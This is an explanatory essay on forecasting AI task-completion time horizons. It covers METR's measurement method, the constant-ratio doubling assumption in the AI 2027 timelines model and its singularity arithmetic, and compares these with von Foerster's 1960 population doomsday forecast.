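# Forecasting AI capability with doubling times that shrink by a constant ratio

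## Doubling times and the length of tasks AI can complete

Some forecasts of AI capability assume that a measured quantity keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that assumption, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so the curve goes to infinity on a date the forecaster can calculate. The best-known forecast of this type is in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It forecasts the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, using data from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

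### Kinds of growth

A doubling time is the calendar time in which a quantity doubles. Dividing one doubling time by the one before it gives the ratio, r. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays the same (r = 1), superexponential if it falls and subexponential if it rises. Suppose that the first doubling takes ten months:

| Growth | Ratio | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
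|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 months |
| Superexponential | 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65 months |
| Subexponential | 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | 159 months |

Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024 in every row, and only the waiting time differs. With a ratio of 0.9, the total wait never exceeds 100 months, no matter how many doublings are added. A date at which a model's curve goes to infinity is called a finite-time singularity.

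Superexponential growth does not always end in a singularity. If successive doublings took 10, 9, 8.5 and 8.25 months and kept approaching eight, growth would be superexponential throughout, but infinitely many doublings would still take forever. Shortening doubling times alone therefore do not establish that the ratio between them is constant, and whether there is a singularity depends on how that ratio changes later.

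### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which it predicts a system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. On most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others.

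The length of a task is then the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, where the ordinary average would make it two and a half. David Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, said in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR did not want people who take much longer than others to dominate the estimate. Where METR had no usable human time, as with 21 tasks in the original set, its researchers estimated one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that in the larger set METR uses now, a task typically had about four human attempts, and 29% of the tasks have a value from an expert instead of a measured time.

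Kwa and colleagues then gave each AI system about eight tries at each task, using a simple program (a "scaffold") that lets it run commands on a computer. An automatic scorer marked each try. For tasks with a graded score, such as how far the AI system reduced a model's error, the researchers set a pass mark at human performance, so that every try counted as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve for each AI system. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length, so the step from one minute to two is as wide as the step from one hour to two. One way to write the curve is

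p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fitting procedure picks to match the successes and failures as closely as possible. If t equals h, the formula gives one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off on either side. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve stands at 0.8.

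Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, makes a convenient example. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and 15 minutes is about a quarter of 59, which makes β almost exactly 1. For this model, then, the odds of success are roughly 59 minutes divided by the length of the task. Applied to five of METR's own example tasks, that rule gives the following:

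| Task | Human time | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 87% |
| Write a script that converts data from one format to another | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Speed up a financial program by writing code for a graphics processor | 8 hours | 11% |

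These percentages depend only on task length. They describe a typical task of that length in METR's collection, and the model may do much better or worse on the specific task named.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not, as it is most commonly misread, to how long an agent can run by itself. When an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. In a METR note of January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the lead author, described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. A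 long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Among tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may complete some every time and others never. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent randomness in the curve comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long.

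The horizon also does not measure the share of jobs AI can do. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can take over a working day. Its human times come from people who were new to the problem, so they are closer to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project. The tasks cover a few technical fields, and most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more human work to fix.

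### The tasks

METR measures each time horizon on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. The first suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and they take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, and were all rated at eight hours. In one of them, the agent must repair a neural network that has been partly scrambled. METR wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps of one to 30 seconds, because early language models failed at everything longer and the record could not otherwise reach back to 2019.

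All the tasks are self-contained, and a program scores each one. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the agent can complete every HCAST task by typing text commands. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train on them, accidentally or deliberately.

Rein gave AXRP three reasons for the emphasis on software. METR worries most about risks that involve programming, hacking and AI research. Developers concentrate on the same fields. Machines can also check whether code works far more easily than whether a story is good. Rein agreed that a measure built on the fields developers care about most will overstate what AI can do elsewhere, but said that if the training methods are general, developers could apply them to other work fairly easily. A software benchmark cannot test how well the methods transfer, so this remains a conjecture.

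In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the suite with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The human times are therefore least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for a forecast of rapid growth.

### The finding of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 and plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a plot, and a straight line fitted the data well. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to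 Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), includes OpenAI's newer o3 model, which has a horizon of 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days.

Comparing two models gives a rough check on the doubling time. The revised paper puts the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at two seconds. Reaching the 59 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later took nearly eleven doublings, or one about every six and a half months.

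The slope of this line is more reliable than any point on it. If METR's experts were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would double and the line would move up without getting steeper. In its announcement of the result, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR calculated that even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift the arrival of a given capability by only about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at seven months each. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while individual horizons changed much more. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger experts tended to get the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling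 time itself.

METR also fitted other curves to the same data. An exponential matched the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The newest models lay somewhat above the exponential trend, but Kwa and colleagues could hardly distinguish the gap from noise. Extending the trend at its long-run slope, they expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that the slope might change, and METR's later estimates for recent years show shorter doubling times.

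Forecasters who accept this record still disagree over three questions. The first is what the ratio will be from now on. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Project's later model, the setting that governs how fast doublings shrink can move the forecast arrival of the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate that setting. The second is what would cause the ratio to differ from 1. Doublings might shorten because each further extension of task length requires fewer new skills, or because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and they might lengthen if developers can no longer increase computing power at the old rate. The third is whether a horizon measured on tidy software tasks represents general capability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' own data to argue that AI reaches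 80% success on real work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, when the best model on METR's chart had an 80% horizon of four hours.

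## How the assumed ratio determines the forecast date

The starting time horizon, the length of the first doubling and the ratio determine every date in a constant-ratio forecast. The ratio has little effect at first. If the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon after a year is 1.9 hours with a ratio of 0.9 and 1.4 hours with a ratio of 1.1. But the dates at which these two forecasts reach a horizon of ten working years are almost eleven years apart.

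### Adding up the doublings

Let D be the first doubling time. The second doubling takes Dr, the third Dr², and so on, so the time for n doublings is

T = D + Dr + Dr² + … + Dr^(n−1)

Multiplying every term by r moves the whole list along by one place: it loses the D at the front and gains Dr^n at the end. Subtracting the new list from the old one cancels everything in between and leaves T − rT = D − Dr^n, or

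T = D(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

If r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total wait approaches a limit,

L = D/(1 − r)

L is the time from the start to the finite-time singularity. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time D, so n doublings take nD. If r is above 1, the formula for T still holds, but T grows without limit as n increases.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a research supplement to AI 2027, provides the inputs for a worked example. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and its central estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months. It gives most of the probability to doubling times that stay constant or shrink by 10% with each doubling, and a smaller share to doubling times that grow by 10%.

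Take two targets. One work-month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is 668 times as long as 15 minutes, or 9.4 doublings away. Ten work-years of 2,000 hours each are 80,000 times as long, or 16.3 doublings away. With r = 0.9 the limit is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Since 0.9^9.4 is about 0.37, the forecast reaches one work-month after 63% of those 45 months, which is 28 months. Other ratios give the following waits:

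| Ratio | One work-month | Ten work-years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 65 months | 168 months | never |
| 1 | 42 months | 73 months | never |
| 0.95 | 34 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 0.9 | 28 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 20 months | 22 months | 22.5 months |

The forecast reaches ten work-years in April 2028 with a ratio of 0.9, in April 2031 with constant doubling times, and in early 2039 with a ratio of 1.1, counting from March 2025. These dates come from arithmetic alone, while Lifland and Jurkovic's full simulation also accounts for progress speeding up as AI takes over research, the extra time AI needs to become faster and cheaper, and models that companies have not yet released.

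### What moves the date

Raising the ratio r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the time until the singularity, because it halves the distance between r and 1. Early data barely distinguish the two ratios, since the dates they predict for the fourth doubling differ by about five weeks. The gap grows to six months for tasks of one work-month, 14 months for tasks of ten work-years and 45 months for tasks of infinite length, so longer-range forecasts depend more on the assumed ratio.

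The lower the ratio, the less the choice of target affects the forecast date. With constant doublings, a horizon of ten work-years arrives 31 months after a horizon of one work-month. The gap is nine months with a ratio of 0.9 and two months with a ratio of 0.8. Choosing the target is one of the hardest judgements in the AI 2027 forecast, which predicts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and cheaper. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon such a system would need on METR's tasks runs from one month to 1,200 years. Under constant doublings, that range puts the date anywhere from 42 to 104 months away. With a ratio of 0.9, the date is 28 to 41 months away, so a forecaster who is confident of the ratio can be very unsure of the target and still give a fairly narrow range of dates.

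The starting level loses its influence in the same way. As the computational physicist who blogs as titotal stressed, neither the start nor the target appears in L = D/(1 − r). According to titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a Reddit user reran the AI 2027 simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The change had so little effect because the doubling times shrink. The lower start adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. With a ratio of 0.9, they only delay a horizon of one work-month from 28 months to 45.

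Lifland answers that the probability of shrinking doubling times should depend on the horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability that doubling times are already shrinking there. In a May 2025 update, he made the shrinking more likely to begin as horizons lengthen, which made the time-horizon model's median forecast date five months later. This deals with the nanosecond case, but it also adds a judgement about the horizon at which the shrinking begins.

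The first doubling time, D, has a simpler effect because every number in the table is proportional to it. Lifland and Jurkovic give an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months for D, which at r = 0.9 puts the singularity between 25 and 90 months away. A long first doubling time can also offset a low ratio. If the first doubling takes nine months and the ratio is 0.9, the forecast reaches ten work-years after 74 months, about the same as with constant doublings of 4.5 months.

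### The smooth curve

The formula for T also gives the time horizon at any moment t. Replacing T with t and writing it as t = L(1 − r^n) gives r^n = 1 − t/L, so the number of doublings completed by then is n = ln(1 − t/L)/ln r. If H₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2^n, which becomes

H(t) = H₀(1 − t/L)^(−a), where a = ln 2/(−ln r)

For r = 0.9, a is 6.58. Halfway to the singularity, after 22.5 months, the horizon in the example is 24 hours. After 90% of the time, it is about 950,000 hours, or 470 work-years, and infinitely many doublings must still occur in the remaining four and a half months. At any point on the curve, the next doubling takes a fixed share of the time left, 1 − r, which is a tenth when r is 0.9.

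Differentiating the curve shows what kind of process would produce it:

dH/dt = (a/L) × H × (H/H₀)^(1/a)

The horizon therefore grows at a rate proportional to H^p, where p = 1 + 1/a = 1 − log₂ r. A ratio of 0.95 gives p of about 1.07, 0.9 gives about 1.15, and 0.8 gives about 1.32. A ratio of 0.5 gives a = 1 and p = 2, which makes the curve a hyperbola, H₀/(1 − t/L). If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the percentage growth rate rises by about 11% whenever the horizon doubles, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11.

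Economists' models of AI that improves AI typically assume that capability grows at a rate proportional to a power of its present level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the growth changes abruptly around an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.999, capability eventually grows like the thousandth power of time, which is slower than any exponential. With 1 it grows exponentially, and with 1.001 it becomes infinite at a finite date. An exponent of 1.001 corresponds to a ratio of 0.9993. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that ratio puts the singularity 541 years away, and no benchmark could distinguish the curve from an exponential within a human lifetime.

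The same formula applies to ratios above 1, where L is negative and the horizon grows polynomially. With r = 1.1, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes times (1 + t/45)^7.3. It grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

### Why the spread of dates is lopsided

The limit D/(1 − r) rises more and more steeply as r approaches 1, so evenly spread guesses about the ratio produce unevenly spread dates. If a forecaster keeps D at 4.5 months and considers every ratio between 0.8 and 1 equally likely, the median ratio is 0.9, which puts the median date of the singularity 45 months away. The singularity has a one-in-ten chance of coming within 25 months (a ratio below 0.82) and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 225 months, or almost 19 years (a ratio above 0.98). The late end of this 80% range is nine times as far from the median as the early end.

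This forecaster cannot sensibly give an average date, because the average wait is infinite. Every ratio below 1 gives a finite wait, but the chance that the wait exceeds T months is 22.5/T, which falls too slowly for the average to be finite. A finite target rules out the longest waits. For a target of ten work-years, the same guesses give a median wait of 37 months and an 80% range of 24 to 63 months. The wait can never exceed 73 months, which is how long it would take if the doubling time stayed constant. If the forecaster also allows ratios above 1, much longer waits become possible again. A ratio of 1.1 gives 14 years, and 1.2 gives 35.

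Lifland and Jurkovic's published forecasts have this shape, although uncertainty about the doubling time and the target also contributes to it. In April 2025, Lifland's time-horizon model gave a median date of August 2027 for the superhuman coder, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The median was less than two years after the early end of the range and more than eleven years before the late end.

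In that first version, each simulated future had a ratio of 0.9, 1 or 1.1. titotal objected that the 10% figure was among the most influential numbers in the model but came with no justification or uncertainty. Lifland added uncertainty in May 2025, and the median date moved by only one month. The ratio still matters. If everything else stays fixed, a higher ratio always gives a later date, so the median date is the date for the median ratio. Spreading the guesses evenly around that ratio therefore leaves the median date unchanged, but it makes very early and very late dates more likely.

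### Doublings that shorten forever without reaching infinity

Doubling times that level off, like the earlier ones that approach eight months, never lead to a singularity. Even doubling times that approach zero don't lead to one if they shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite.

Suppose the doubling times are D, D/2, D/3, D/4 and so on. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before it is then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, rising towards 1. The third and fourth doubling times add up to more than D/2, and so do the next four, the next eight and so on. The total time therefore grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings could not happen in a finite time.

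A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. In another of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and someone who saw those figures might well conclude that a singularity was coming. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability after t months is e^(0.05t²) times its starting level, which is finite at every finite date. The exponent is the integral of the growth rate, 0.1t. The time needed for n doublings is proportional to the square root of n, so it grows without limit as n increases.

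For comparison, the table sets the first doubling to 4.5 months in all three patterns and starts each at 15 minutes:

| Pattern | First four doublings, in months | One work-month | Ten work-years | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio of 0.9 | 4.5, 4.1, 3.6, 3.3 | 28 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| D, D/2, D/3, … | 4.5, 2.3, 1.5, 1.1 | 13 months | 15 months | never |
| Growth rate rising steadily from zero | 4.5, 1.9, 1.4, 1.2 | 14 months | 18 months | never |

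Both patterns without a singularity reach ten work-years in less than half the time the constant-ratio pattern takes. The D/n pattern stays ahead of the constant-ratio pattern for more than 12,000 doublings. Whether a curve ends in a singularity therefore has little to do with how soon it reaches a practically relevant level.

A forecast can hold even if the singularity never occurs. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Modellers usually expect reality to depart from the curve before then, but even a curve that holds only briefly may cover a very large range of capability. Suppose that doublings shorten by 10% each until they last one month, and then stay at one month. The curve no longer has a singularity, but it still reaches ten work-years after 37 months, because the doubling time does not reach the one-month floor until the sixteenth doubling.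 A three-month floor would move the date from 37 to 52 months. Ord thinks some floor is likely because the generation time, the time one cycle takes in which AI helps to build better AI, probably cannot shrink to zero. Refuting the forecast for 2028 therefore requires showing that the shortening stops before the target is reached, not just that infinite capability is impossible.

Data from a limited period cannot settle which pattern holds. Doubling times that fall as D/n never lead to a singularity, while those that fall as D/n^1.01 lead to one after about 38 years, though even the hundredth doubling time differs by less than 5% between the two. titotal found the same problem when fitting two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's measurements. One has a constant ratio of about 0.92, and the other has an exponent that is quadratic in time, like Ord's example. They fit almost equally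 well, but by 2030 the constant-ratio curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives one of a few months.

### A singularity forecast for November 2026

One constant-ratio forecast has already run its full course. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, ranging from about the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals in a confined space compete as their numbers rise, which slows their growth. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so for them growth per head might rise with numbers instead. The best fit was

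N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the singularity. The fit placed that date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal falls in mid-November, and the paper's full title names Friday 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday.

An exponent of 0.99 means a ratio of about 0.497, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before, and the next was always due after about half of the time left. The paper prints that share as 0.445, but its own general formula gives 0.503. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7%. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper gives the accuracy of its own forecast as about ten years, because that forecast extends the record by only 4%.

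Critics thought the result absurd. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) describes one objection, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but the curve does not require such a doubling until 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion, so the objection could not show when the forecast would fail. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the prediction would be proved unreliable in record time, but he was wrong by about three decades.

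For most of that time the curve was more accurate than demographers' projections, which repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall summarised in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve gave 2.8 billion people in 1960 and 5.6 billion in late 1993, and that doubling came roughly on time. The next doubling was due by 2010 and has still not happened. The population was about 8.3 billion when the forecast date arrived, according to the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, whereas the curve had passed 25 billion by 2020.

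Accounts differ slightly on when population fell behind the forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts it at around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still ahead of schedule in 1994. The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The curve required only about 1.6% that year (0.99 divided by the 64 years left), so population was gaining on the forecast. By 1993 the curve required 2.9%, and actual growth had been slowing for three decades. Comparing only the level of population with the curve would have seemed to confirm the forecast for 30 years after doubling times had begun to lengthen.

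The 5.5-year error bars understated the uncertainty in the date because they measured only the scatter of the estimates around one curve, and other curves fit the same estimates. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve, notes that a singularity around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That exponent corresponds to a ratio of 0.55, so changing the ratio by about 0.05 moves the date by more than 70 years.

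However, no constant ratio would have made the forecast correct, because the actual ratio changed. Birchenall thinks the forecast failed because von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that the conditions of their time would last. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birth patterns began to change in the 1960s, as contraception became easier to get and more women had schooling and paid work. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended to prevent their forecast from coming true.

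## The case that each doubling gets easier as tasks get longer

Von Foerster's forecast failed because its ratio did not last, so anyone who forecasts shrinking doubling times needs a reason to expect them to keep shrinking. The AI 2027 forecasters have two reasons. The first is that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. The second, which would apply even if people did all the research, is that each doubling of the time horizon may take less progress than the one before, because long tasks require much the same skills whatever their length.

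### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

Lifland and Jurkovic argued briefly in April 2025 that, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. They assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A work-month is about 21 times as long as an eight-hour day, or 4.4 doublings, so the step from one month to two should take 0.9^4.4, or 0.63, times as long as the step from one day to two. If the step from one day to two takes AI developers six months, the step from one month to two should take just under four.

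Lifland developed the argument later that year in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. For simplicity, he sorts skills into two groups. Whether someone can do a task of a minute or two depends mostly on specialised knowledge. Long tasks depend more on what he calls long-horizon agency, which includes making and revising plans, splitting a task into parts, sensing which directions are promising, and noticing mistakes. Anyone working on a long project repeatedly splits off a part and attempts it. If it works, they move on, and if it fails, they try again or rethink the plan.

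A two-year project involves more rounds of this loop than a one-year project, but the loop is the same, so an AI system that gets better at it should improve on all long tasks at once. Specialised knowledge doesn't carry over in the same way, since knowing one programming library well is little help with a question about cryptography. Lifland concludes that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

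The argument depends on AI acquiring these skills roughly as people do, which Lifland and Jurkovic themselves called unclear. AI systems had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do. Lifland and Jurkovic also said that doublings would get harder if each longer horizon required large amounts of training on tasks of that length. titotal thinks something like this is likely, because examples and tutorials are much more plentiful for short tasks. In titotal's view, an amateur might get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience.

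People also learn while they work. As titotal points out, someone who took on a hundred-year task might spend the first few years getting another degree and finding a mentor, whereas an AI system would need retraining to change as much. The ease with which people move from one-year to ten-year projects may therefore be weak evidence about a system that stops learning once its developer releases it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI 2027 forecasters, lists learning on the job and the amount of data AI needs as the two weaknesses of current methods that seem especially plausible to him. But he thinks human-level learning on the job may be only a few years away, and that very large stores of notes and regular retraining might make up for its absence.

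Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish how much easier each doubling gets. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding projects, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. His estimates implied a ratio of about 0.93 when he compared the step from one hour to four with the step from one week to four, and about 0.7 when he compared one to four weeks with one to four years. The difference becomes large over several doublings. Between five and six doublings separate an hour from a work-week, and about as many separate a work-week from a work-year. Going from a work-week to a work-year takes about two-thirds as much progress as going from an hour to a work-week if the ratio is 0.93, and about an eighth as much if it is 0.7.

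These estimates suggest that doublings get slightly easier at first and much easier once tasks last weeks or months, so they don't support a constant ratio. METR's first suite had no tasks that long, so the measurements that Lifland and Jurkovic started from couldn't be used to test the part of the range where the argument is strongest. Lifland doesn't consider his estimates strong evidence, but he gives them substantial weight because there is so little other evidence.

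### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

Kwa and colleagues made a more general argument in the paper that introduced time horizons. If an AI system eventually succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can do, however long the task, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such a system ever exists, the horizon must have outgrown every exponential.

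From this, a forecaster can infer how the curve ends but not its shape before then. The horizon could double at a steady pace until shortly before that system arrives and then jump. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable, but its best guess is that the change will be gradual enough to notice earlier. Kokotajlo adds that a forecaster who expects a jump should still be unsure of its date, so the probability that it has already happened should rise fairly smoothly over time. That is a good reason to give some probability to early dates, but not to think that the doublings happening now are getting 10% shorter.

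The argument also depends on what a time horizon measures. One reader told the AI Futures Project that even a godlike superintelligence would be a finite system, so its horizon might rise from 1,000 years to 10,000 but would always be finite. This objection is reasonable if the horizon measures the intrinsic difficulty of a task, such as the number of steps in it, because some tasks will always be too hard. But the forecasters define the horizon relative to people, so an infinite horizon requires only that AI can do whatever people can do, at a high enough success rate.

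For the same reason, they don't expect every measure of AI to behave like this. Lifland's best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, will rise in a straight line as effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows exponentially. The equivalent for a time horizon would be doubling at a constant rate. The case for shrinking doublings therefore depends partly on the measure used, and it doesn't imply that AI capability in general will accelerate.

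An AI system could match human experts and still not have an infinite horizon as METR measures it, because the experts also fail more often on longer tasks. Jurkovic puts the experts' own time horizon at only about 90 minutes. METR takes a task's length from successful attempts alone, so an AI system that failed exactly as often as the experts would get the same short horizon. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave this as a reason to doubt that horizons would ever become infinite, though they thought extremely long horizons would still lend some support to shrinking doubling times.

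By the end of the year, the forecasters had made their definition more precise and thought infinite horizons likely. A success now had to be as fast as the median person doing similar work at the AI company, and the AI could use only a proportionate share of the company's computing power. Longer tasks thus come with more time and more computation. The forecasters describe three ways in which the success rate of a system with better long-horizon agency than people might vary with task length:

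| Success rate as tasks get longer | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Rises, because the system's advantage over people grows | Infinite |
| Falls, but levels off above 80% | Infinite |
| Falls below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks | Finite, but extremely long |

They consider the finite case much less likely than the other two but don't rule it out, and they admit that it makes the trend's shape harder to predict. The logistic curve that METR fits to its results can represent only the finite case, because the predicted success rate always approaches zero as tasks get longer.

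Lifland tests the idea with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. If coders always succeed at tasks they are able to do, the faster coder always finishes in time and has an infinite horizon. If success is partly luck, the faster coder can make 100 attempts in the time allowed. The coder then has at least an 80% chance of completing the task if each attempt has at least a 1.6% chance of success and the coder can tell when one has worked. A coder a million times faster needs only a 1.6 in a million chance per attempt.

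The result depends on whether the chance of success has a floor. If it instead kept falling with task length, on the same formula as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, it would drop to 1.6% on tasks of about 92 hours. That length would be the 80% horizon of the coder who is 100 times faster, and the coder who is a million times faster would have an 80% horizon of about 470 work-years. This is far longer than a forecast of coding automation requires, but it is finite, so speed alone does not guarantee an infinite horizon. Lifland expects that superintelligent AI would also plan better than people, and thinks it might be able to simulate a human coder at high speed. He concludes that infinite horizons are likely but not certain.

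### The April 2025 model

The time-horizon-extension model uses these ideas to forecast dates. It starts from the same 15-minute horizon and 4.5-month doubling time as the earlier worked example. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between three doubling times: METR's long-run figure of seven months, a figure of about 3.5 months since 2024 based on few data points, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of software problems.

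Each simulation runs until AI reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. It then adds time for making the system fast and efficient enough (a central estimate of four months) and subtracts the lead that companies' internal models have over public ones (1.2 months). To meet the speed and efficiency requirement, a company would have to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer, on 5% of its computing power.

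The two forecasters agreed on most of this but not on the horizon needed:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that doublings shrink by 10% | 45% | 40% |
| Probability that they stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Probability that they grow by 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% horizon needed (80% range) | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work-months (16 hours to 2 work-years) |
| Median date from this model (80% range) | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
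| Median date, all things considered (80% range) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

Lifland first judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work. He then raised the figure to ten work-years for METR's tasks, because they are tidier than real work and are timed on people who don't know the code. When METR's experts fixed problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Jurkovic put more weight on the human experts' horizon of 90 minutes, which suggests that AI could outperform people on many coding tasks well before its horizon reaches years.

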